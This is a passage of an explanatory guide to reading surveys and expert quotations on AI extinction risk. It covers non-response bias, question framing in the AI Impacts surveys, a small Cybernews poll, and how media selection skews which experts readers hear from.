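q = rt / (rt + 1 − t),

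and solving for t gives

t = q / (q + r(1 − q)).

The same correction is easier to make in odds, by dividing the survey's odds by r. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the odds are 2 to 3. With r = 3 they become 2 to 9, so the true share is 2 in 11, or 18%. With r = 1.5, the true share is 31%.

The table applies the formula to that example and to two 2024 results that Portfolio reports for all three versions of the extinction question combined (1,489 answers). One column covers the opposite bias, in which concerned researchers are less likely to reply.

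| Share of respondents | True share if r = 2/3 | True share if r = 1.5 | True share if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (example) | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 51% (gave at least a 10% chance) | 61% | 41% | 26% |
| 26% (gave at least a 25% chance) | 35% | 19% | 10% |

Nobody has measured r for concern about AI, but we can judge which values are plausible. With 10% of people answering overall, r = 3 means that about 20% of the concerned researchers replied, compared with 7% of the rest. At r = 1.5 the rates are 12% and 8%. Response rates for men and women differed by about that much in the 2023 round, so 1.5 is easy to believe. A threefold gap seems large for an invitation that doesn't mention risk, though it's possible. On that reasoning, the true share of concerned researchers in 2024 is more likely to be around 40% than around 25%.

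Correcting for different response rates affects some claims much more than others. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" would be false if concerned researchers were just 1.05 times as likely to reply as the others, because that would bring the true share down from 51% to below half. The claim that such views are more than a fringe is far harder to overturn. For the true share to be only 10%, concerned researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply, for example if about half of them replied and only 5% of the others did.

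Bias can also be much larger than a survey's usual margin of error. With 1,489 answers, chance alone gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way. An r of 1.5 moves the result by 10 points, and would do so even in a sample ten times as large, so the response pattern matters more here than the sample size. AI Impacts introduces the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

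Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, a survey with a low response rate can only place the true share within a wide range. If 10% replied and 51% of them are concerned, the concerned respondents make up 5% of everyone invited. The true share is 5% if none of the other researchers agrees with them, and 95% if all of them do. With a response rate of 60%, the limits are 31% and 71%. The advantage of the medical journals' standard is that it leaves less room for bias, though it doesn't guarantee an unbiased result.

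AI Impacts could narrow the range by measuring r more directly. It suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the higher payment brought in many more researchers and their answers looked the same, large values of r would be hard to defend. A cheaper check would be to compare people who answered the first email with people who answered only after several reminders. The late respondents are probably more like those who never replied, although it's uncertain how much more.

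### The laboratory staff who are missing

No value of r can correct for people who had no chance to answer. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems, are probably under-represented. These companies have published less and less at the six venues, and a researcher whose employer keeps her work secret may never appear on the list. The list also leaves out anyone who publishes only at specialist meetings on AI ethics.

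For a claim about AI researchers in general, the missing laboratory staff may not matter much, because they are a small part of a large field. Suppose they make up 5% of it, the survey misses all of them, and 90% of them are concerned. Including them would raise the share of researchers who are concerned from 51% to only 53%. Widening the list of venues also made little difference in 2023, when AI Impacts went from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

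The gap is much more serious when a writer uses the survey to support a claim about "the people building this technology". That phrase suggests the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom the survey covers worst. Their views may well differ from those of other researchers, and it isn't obvious in which direction. They see systems before the public does, they earn their living from the technology, and some of them took the job because they were worried about safety.

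Comparing academia with industry helps somewhat. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of extinction risk was at least 5% in both groups, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk in the O'Donovan survey. But "industry" includes everyone who works on AI at any company, so the staff of a few frontier laboratories could hold very different views without changing its average much.

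More direct evidence comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. It refers to "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. This shows that concern inside the companies extends well beyond a few people who have resigned. Like the 2023 letter on extinction, though, it doesn't show how many people declined to sign, so the share of staff who are concerned remains unknown. If 10,000 employees could have signed, 14% did, and if 30,000 could have, fewer than 5% did. Others may have agreed but preferred not to say so in public. The signatories also may not all be researchers.

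Interviews with laboratory staff have a similar limit. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded 22 conversations with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. It had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say and that safety-team members are over-represented.

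A proper survey of this group would need a list of staff that doesn't depend on conference papers. The contributor lists in some of the companies' technical reports might be a place to start. Even then, employees might not answer candidly, or at all.

### The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers

In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about the dangers of AI and how fast it should be developed. News reports on the results seem to disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says in its headline that almost 40% want to slow the development of advanced systems. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, from France, says in a subheading that more than half of the researchers want to ease off.

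Both reports describe the same poll, with the same dates (1 to 9 October), number of participants and percentages. Of the participants, 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7% wanted it temporarily suspended and 25.5% wanted it to continue at its present speed. Playtech's headline uses only the first figure, while Alliancy's subheading evidently combines the first two, which total 54.9%.

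Adding them is reasonable, since anyone who wants a pause presumably thinks development is going too fast. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This is very probably the same poll. But "stopping" is stronger than the temporary suspension that Playtech and Alliancy describe, and fewer than one in six respondents chose even that.

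The sample is also small. The percentages fit 102 answers to this question, with 40 people for slowing down, 16 for a pause and 26 for the current pace. More than half of those who answered favored slowing down or a pause, but even a random sample of this size couldn't establish that for researchers in general. The 95% margin of error on the combined 54.9% would be almost 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half.

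We have little reason to think that the sample was random. Playtech says that participants had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review). This is a much looser requirement than a paper at one of the ESPAI's six venues. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how Cybernews found these people or how many it approached, so we can't calculate a response rate. The result deserves some respect if Cybernews emailed 200 people chosen at random, but r could be very large if it advertised the poll to readers of its articles about AI dangers.

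The same uncertainty affects any comparison with the ESPAI. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% of the ESPAI's respondents said that slower global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose something faster. The 54.9% in the Cybernews poll may reflect a sharp turn towards caution, which the events of 2026 could well have caused, but it may also reflect differences in the question and in who answered. The two surveys are closer on the risk of catastrophe. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten of the Cybernews participants gave at least a 10% probability to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, while 51% of the ESPAI's respondents gave at least that probability to extinction or similar disempowerment. This agreement is only weak evidence about the field, because worried researchers may have been more willing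 to answer both surveys.

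## Judge what the survey question measured

Even a survey that everyone in a field answered could mislead, because answers depend on how the organisers word the question. This dependence can be large in the ESPAI, where AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers must come from the wording or from the surrounding questions. When the versions are about the same thing, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording rather than the substance.

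### Every task or every occupation

Most people who quote dates from the ESPAI quote those for HLMI, which covers every task. AI Impacts asks a different group of respondents about "full automation of labor". As Grace and colleagues report the question, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Both questions include the same instructions about feasibility and about work that calls for a human.

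In 2023, the 1,714 answers about HLMI gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 answers about full automation gave a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio, which is still a gap of 56 years.

These dates are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it isn't clear why automating surgery would take another two generations. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this the weirdest part of the survey and wonders whether researchers really expect the world to acquire such machines and then "sit on that for several generations". Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so perhaps no individual researcher expects this. But the groups were random, so their average answers should have been close if respondents took the questions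 to mean the same thing.

"We do not know what accounts for this gap", Grace and colleagues write. They mention several possibilities:

- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected.
- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The full-automation question comes after several others. Respondents first predict when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that will be among the last to go, and put a date on that too.

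The assumption about science probably explains little of the 69-year gap, since respondents would have to think a major disruption very likely for it to delay the date that much. The earlier questions seem to matter more. Someone who has just decided that machines won't be able to replace judges until 2150 can hardly say that they will be able to do every job by 2060. Nobody asks the HLMI group to think of the hardest task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by dropping the earlier questions for half of the full-automation group.

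Another result suggests that researchers don't expect the automation of all occupations to take so long. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 282 respondents estimated how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median probability was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If most researchers expect machines to be vastly better at every profession within thirty years of HLMI, they shouldn't expect to wait 69 years for machines that are merely better.

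Careless definitions can hide what is puzzling about the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as evidence of framing effects, but they describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, and it would make a long wait for full automation quite reasonable. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary just as much. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. A researcher could agree that such a system exists and still expect HLMI in 2042, since no present system can do every task, including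 the physical ones.

A writer can quote either ESPAI date with its definition, but should give both when the argument depends on how soon AI will match people. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" isn't an acceptable summary, because the same survey supports 2098 about as well. Averaging the two to get 2070 isn't acceptable either, because neither group gave that answer.

Some claims hold under both wordings. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Those dates are only ten years apart, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. So under either wording, respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2037, which is the more useful finding for many policy decisions.

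### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of its timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that HLMI will exist in 10 years, in 20 years and at one later date. Each respondent gets only one of the two framings throughout the survey.

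A researcher with a settled view should give consistent answers whether the survey fixes the probability and asks for the number of years, or fixes the years and asks for the probability. If she thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" to the first question and "50%" to the second. But in 2023, the group given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, while the group given fixed years forecast it within 34. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

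Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect. One possibility is that 10 and 20 years sound soon, so people who are unsure give low percentages, whereas asking for the year when HLMI has a 90% chance of existing encourages them to picture it arriving. Whatever the cause, many respondents apparently don't have a date in mind beforehand and work one out from cues in the question.

The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' dates, 2040 and 2057, and there is no particular reason to think it is closer to what researchers believe than either of them. A survey that uses only one framing has the same problem, but its readers can't see how different the answer might have been. Framing effects distort comparisons between rounds of the same survey less, as long as the wording and the mix of framings stay the same.

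The analysts' choices matter too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. She never named a date for 50%, so any such date is an estimate from a curve fitted to her answers. With a gamma curve, the type AI Impacts uses, the estimate is about 64 years away. With a log-normal curve, another common choice, it is about 73 years away. Both curves match her three answers to within a percentage point, so her answers give no reason to prefer one date over the other.

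### The questions about catastrophe

The 2023 survey repeated the three questions behind the "half of AI researchers" claim and added a version of the extinction question limited to "the next 100 years". Nearly all respondents got the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one of the three about extinction or similar disempowerment.

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
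|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, share given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians are close together, but the outcome question oddly has the lowest mean of the four. It assumes that very powerful AI will exist, and "extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and probably much else, both of which should raise the answers. Respondents may have given "extremely bad" a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes, or some may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

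The control question again drew higher answers than the broader extinction question. The questions received several times as many answers as in 2022, so noise is a less likely explanation this time. People probably find a specific story about losing control more plausible than an unspecified catastrophe.

The median for the control question is twice as high as the others, but this exaggerates the difference. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. It is 5% when 47% of respondents say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do, so a difference of four percentage points in that share has doubled the median. A similarly small shift may explain why the extinction question's median rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, when the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

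AI Impacts draws a more cautious conclusion from how the questions are logically related. Anyone who sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years, or from loss of control alone, should see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe from any AI cause at any time. The median answer was 5% or more on every version of the question, so it is reasonable to say that the median researcher put the overall risk at 5% or more.

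A median also doesn't show how widely opinions vary. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in the December 2024 results a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little overstated, since about three-quarters of the respondents agreed that the risk is at least 1%, which would be unacceptable for most technologies. But the spread is a good reason not to quote 10% as the field's shared estimate.

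Comparing different surveys is much less informative than comparing random groups within one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that reused the extinction question with the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis and offered ranges to choose from, whereas the ESPAI lets people write any number. The audience had also chosen to attend, and answered more than two years after the researchers in the ESPAI. The paper lists all these as possible reasons for the difference in results, and nobody can tell how much the new wording contributed.

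### What respondents had in mind

AI Impacts deliberately included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in its survey question to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Headlines such as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* leave out disempowerment. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that extinction itself makes up only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when given the chance, and AI researchers often seem more worried about outcomes other than extinction.

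Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that it doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. He also said it was unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Two people who both answer 5% may indeed be picturing completely different events. This would be a serious flaw in a risk analysis, but it matters less if the aim is to learn whether researchers rule out a catastrophe of any kind. AI Impacts also tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means, which should catch the worst misunderstandings.

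### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports an experiment suggesting that this could greatly affect survey results. One group was given examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and stated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered the question in its usual form. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

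The participants were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen with their own respondents, though they think that knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make it smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons for doubting that it explains the ESPAI results:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%.
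- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be strange if these were all clumsy ways of writing tiny numbers, or if a field with many estimates above 10% had hardly any around 5%.
- As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
- People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than people who hadn't, although they had presumably met other examples of unlikely events along the way.

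The second reason is the strongest. A quarter of the 2024 respondents wrote 25% or more, and a researcher who writes 25% plainly doesn't mean "one in a million". The first reason applies only to people who have a definite tiny number in mind. Someone without one might well choose 5% as a polite way of saying "small, but I can't rule it out". The last reason is weak, because worry may be what made those people start thinking about the subject.

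The experiment is hard to interpret because it changed both the examples and the form of the answer. An example of 1 in 300,000 may pull estimates down, just as a percentage scale may push them up. A direct test would give some ESPAI respondents the "1 in X" form without examples, some the examples with percentages, and some the "1 in X" form with examples. Until someone runs that test, the exact medians deserve little trust. But the finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk would hold even if every answer of 5% or below meant zero, because it depends on the answers of 10% or more.

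### What worries researchers most

More than 4,000 AI researchers took part in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), and only about 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern, Portfolio reports. This seems to contradict the findings above. The response rate was 4%, and AI Impacts also objects that the organisers chose the population in a way that isn't transparent and apparently excluded 20% of the completed answers. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so its criticism isn't disinterested. But the two surveys' results would be compatible even if both surveys were perfect.

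The ESPAI measures how likely researchers think an outcome is, while the open question measures what worries them most. Suppose every researcher in a field thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding politics with fake videos. If the fake videos worry them all more because they are nearly certain and already happening, nobody will name existential risk as their main concern, even though the median probability of extinction will be 10%.

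Many of the researchers who answered the ESPAI evidently believe both that the public worries about the wrong things and that the risk of catastrophe isn't negligible. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, although half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

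The result to cite depends on the claim. The open question is better evidence of what researchers want governments to deal with first, but it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss existential risk. Nor does a median of 10% show that they consider it the most important problem in AI.

### Did the funders shape the answers?

Scientific American reports a broader criticism, that AI Impacts' funding and the framing of its questions inflate the answers about risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them take an "AI-doomer,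 existential-risk perspective", and objected that some ask respondents to assume that HLMI will be built.

Grace told the magazine that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. In the *FAQ* she argues that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She also says that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that while trying to bias the results.

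Her point about incentives isn't very reassuring, because a researcher can share her funders' outlook without trying to please them. The published results are a better defence. Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI applies to the outcome question, which produced the lowest mean of the four. The extinction questions don't assume HLMI. AI Impacts also reports the 2116 date for full automation, which an alarmist would have been tempted to leave out because it makes advanced AI look remote.

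The charge is more convincing about the choice of subjects. A survey that asks everyone about extinction twice will produce headlines about extinction, whatever its organisers intend. Asking about extinction could also make it seem more likely to respondents. AI Impacts replies that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Respondents were assigned to the two halves at random, so critics could use the public dataset to check whether the order changed the answers to the outcome question.

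### What to look for in a questionnaire

- the full definition of the event, and whether the person citing the survey has kept to it
- anything respondents had to assume, such as that HLMI will exist or that science won't be disrupted
- the questions that came just before, especially if they brought an extreme case to mind
- the form of the answer (a year, a percentage, odds, a choice of ranges or free text)
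- other wordings of the same question, and how far apart the answers were
- whether people were judging how likely something is or how much it worries them compared with other things

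## Allow for how quoted experts were chosen

Survey organisers send their questions to everyone on a list, regardless of what those people think. The experts in news stories, films and open letters usually appear because somebody already knew, or soon found out, what they would say. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the content of an opinion affects whether we hear it. Readers may get a false idea of what experts in the field think even if every quotation is accurate and every speaker is eminent.

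### A reporter with a hundred telephone numbers

Suppose a reporter wants to quote a researcher who is alarmed about AI. She has a random list of 100 researchers from a large field, and she keeps calling until she finds one. If 5% of the field is alarmed, she fails only if all 100 calls go to the other 95%, so her chance of success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

If half the field is alarmed, she is almost certain to succeed, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1.006. A reader who thought them equally probable before opening the newspaper should now give 50.1% to the hypothesis that half the field is alarmed. A colleague looking for someone to call the worry nonsense would succeed just as easily in a field where only 5% think so.

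The reporter herself can learn much more, because she knows how many calls she made.

| What happened | Probability if 5% are alarmed | Probability if half are alarmed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She found someone within 100 calls | 0.994 | 1.000 | about 1 |
| The first person she called was alarmed | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 in favor of half |
| Thirteen people were calm and the fourteenth was alarmed | 0.026 | 0.00006 | 420 in favor of 5% |

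The printed quotation is the same in all three cases. When evidence has been filtered, the rule is to update on the fact that this reporter, choosing sources in this way, found this quotation. A reader who updates on "an AI researcher is alarmed", as though the reporter had called one researcher at random, uses a likelihood ratio of 10 when the right one is about 1.

Readers seldom know how an expert was chosen and have to guess. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that the reporter phoned one expert and printed whatever she heard, and a four in five chance that she searched. The ratio then rises only to 1.1.

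The quotation does show that a particular person, with a particular record, holds the view. The story is also fair evidence against the idea that practically nobody in the field is alarmed, because if only one researcher in 1,000 were, 100 calls would turn one up less than 10% of the time.

A quotation may also contain reasons, and a reason is no worse because the reporter had to search for it. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much their race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. A reader can weigh that argument without knowing how many of Irving's colleagues accept it. But reporters select arguments too, so someone who reads ten good arguments for alarm from a writer who was collecting them learns little about how good the opposing arguments are.

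A quotation from someone who has changed his mind is usually more informative than one from someone who has said the same thing for twenty years. Chivers describes Paul Christiano, who warned of a loss of control in September 2026, as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His reasons for changing his mind are worth finding out. But in any large field a few people will be changing their minds in each direction, and reporters are likely to notice the famous ones.

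### Where the selection happens

Many researchers have no opinion worth quoting, so the pool of quotable experts is unrepresentative before a reporter contacts anyone. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 chosen at random from those with 2021 papers at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences and five recommended by other people. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates reports that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the next fifty years or heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The five recommended researchers had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". A journalist working from recommendations would have met people like those five and could easily have taken them for typical. Opinions in the field have probably firmed up since 2022, but reporters still have little reason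 to quote someone who hasn't thought about the subject. This favors people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure that the whole subject is nonsense.

Employers select for opinions as well. Laboratory researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave universities to join the leading companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a culture interview for all Anthropic job candidates. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A company that hires this way will employ many people who take the dangers seriously, so a worried Anthropic researcher is weaker evidence about the field than an equally worried one from a firm that doesn't ask such questions. But people who think the work is indefensible will mostly stay away or leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind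 says he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Laboratory staff may therefore include relatively few people who expect little to come of AI or who think nobody should be building it.

#### Who is willing and free to speak

Social pressure in universities has mostly favored sceptics. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor, as saying that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. It also quotes a researcher who now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", so the pressure has probably eased. Some academics who say in 2026 that they are worried may already have been worried in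 2020 without saying so.

Company staff face different pressures. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. Such agreements silence critics and leave their calmer colleagues free to talk. Resignation essays, however, overrepresent critics, since someone who leaves for a better salary has no reason to publish one. Critics also get some organised encouragement to speak out. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that the world needs more staff who object loudly inside these companies, and who sometimes quit and speak up in public.

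When one person speaks out, it can become easier for others to do the same. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Jacob Coxon's resignation the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view to themselves began to state it once others had. Suppose 1,000 employees are worried and the share who say so publicly rises from 1% to 5%. The public will hear 50 warnings instead of 10, although nobody has changed their mind. The incidents of summer 2026 may well have changed minds too, and a count of public warnings can't show how much of the rise came from new worry and how much from new willingness to speak.

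A count of resignations also combines people with different worries. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said when he resigned that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". But thezvi writes that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk and objects to a poor safety culture on more mundane grounds. He therefore doesn't belong in a list of resignations cited as evidence that insiders expect extinction.

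#### Whom reporters and organisers know

Journalists covering AI have tended to rely on industry sources. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets for its factsheet *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. This was in 2018, when industry sources were mostly optimistic about products.

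Among academics, a few famous people get most of the attention. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examines which AI scholars the news mentions. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), it found that over 30 years the ten most cited scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and Britain, and that the press favored scholars with industry ties. The study covers only the field's most prominent scholars, so the 70% is presumably a share of their mentions, not of mentions of all the experts journalists quoted. In Canada, researchers found the name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, nearly 500 times in 344 articles, according to The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*.

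When coverage depends on so few people, one of them can change its tone by changing his mind, even if the rest of the field doesn't. Bengio supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he and Geoffrey Hinton are now among the best-known people to warn about AI. A reader who sees the two of them quoted in twenty stories has learned the opinions of only two experts.

The label "expert" can also depend on where someone works. According to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, the "experts" the *New York Times* quoted on what a technology can do were typically from the commercial industry. The newspaper quoted academics and people from non-profits less often, and tended to present them as sceptics or contrarians whatever they said. This favours industry insiders, whether hopeful or frightened, over people who think the insiders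 exaggerate what they have built.

People who organise interviews may choose interviewees from their own circles. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that everyone approached for an interview was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. That is a sensible choice for a project about how safety researchers think, but we can't use the number of worried interviewees to draw conclusions about AI researchers in general.

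#### What gets published and repeated

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that AI stories in North America emphasize caution disproportionately. Much of the difference from other regions disappears once the analysis controls for how negative the stories are, and North American news is also more negative than news elsewhere when AI isn't the main subject. An American newspaper may therefore quote an alarmed expert partly because its editors prefer negative stories. But the Reuters Institute describes AI coverage overall as industry-led and generally positive, so readers can't make the same correction for alarmism in all AI coverage.

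Interviewees can also withhold material. Of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed, 83 agreed to share anonymous transcripts. AI Impacts says on the page listing its own interviews about extinction risk that it is still waiting for permission to publish more summaries. It is hard to guess whether these gaps make experts look more or less worried than they are, since a company employee might hesitate to publish a high risk estimate, while an academic might not want to publish any estimate.

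Interviewers sometimes skip a question with the people most likely to reject it. Gates's *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports that the interviewer was less likely to ask one question of participants who thought that human-level AI would never happen or that the arguments about alignment were invalid, to avoid frustrating them. The answers to that question therefore come disproportionately from people who accepted its premise.

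Then other people repeat the most striking parts. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, mentions "researchers", but the summary supplied with the article names only him. The headline of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, would be accurate whether three researchers held this view or 30,000. Flat dismissals are also easy to repeat, but an estimate like "perhaps 3%, depending on what you count" is hard to turn into a headline.

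Small preferences at each of these stages multiply. Suppose an alarmed researcher is twice as likely as a calm one to pass each of five stages: having a quotable view, being willing to state it, talking to a reporter, having the quotation published and having it repeated. She is then 32 times as likely to reach the reader. If 5% of the field is alarmed, 63% of the experts the reader sees quoted will be. If two of the five stages favor calm researchers by the same factor instead, the figure falls to about 10%. Since the stages can favor either group, a reader who knows only that selection took place can't tell whether the field is more or less worried than the experts quoted.

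### Two sets of interviews

Palisade Research, which had published 12 of its 22 filmed interviews with laboratory staff by autumn 2026, admits that its sample isn't representative. It recruited interviewees through its own contacts. SMARTmania reports that one of them, Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and that another, Nanda, called his own figure of at least 10% absurdly high.

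Palisade Research, which made the series, also has a message to convey. It describes its mission as helping people build the understanding needed "to avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents", and it says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Palisade's founder and head, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but that the field lacked people to explain it to the public. Ladish appears in the series and is the only one of the 12 who has worked for Anthropic.

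The interviews still show that several named people with first-hand knowledge of the leading laboratories see a large risk of extinction and will say so on camera, and viewers can judge their reasons. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind even invited suspicion of herself because a laboratory pays her. But the 12 interviews can't show what share of laboratory staff agree. The other ten won't settle that either, although they could show how Palisade chose the first 12. The rest will probably sound much like those if Palisade published the interviews in the order in which it finished editing them, and will be calmer if it led with the most striking ones.

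Field and colleagues tried harder to include disagreement among their 25 interviewees. They searched the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and wrote to both critics and defenders of such scenarios. They also asked their first interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

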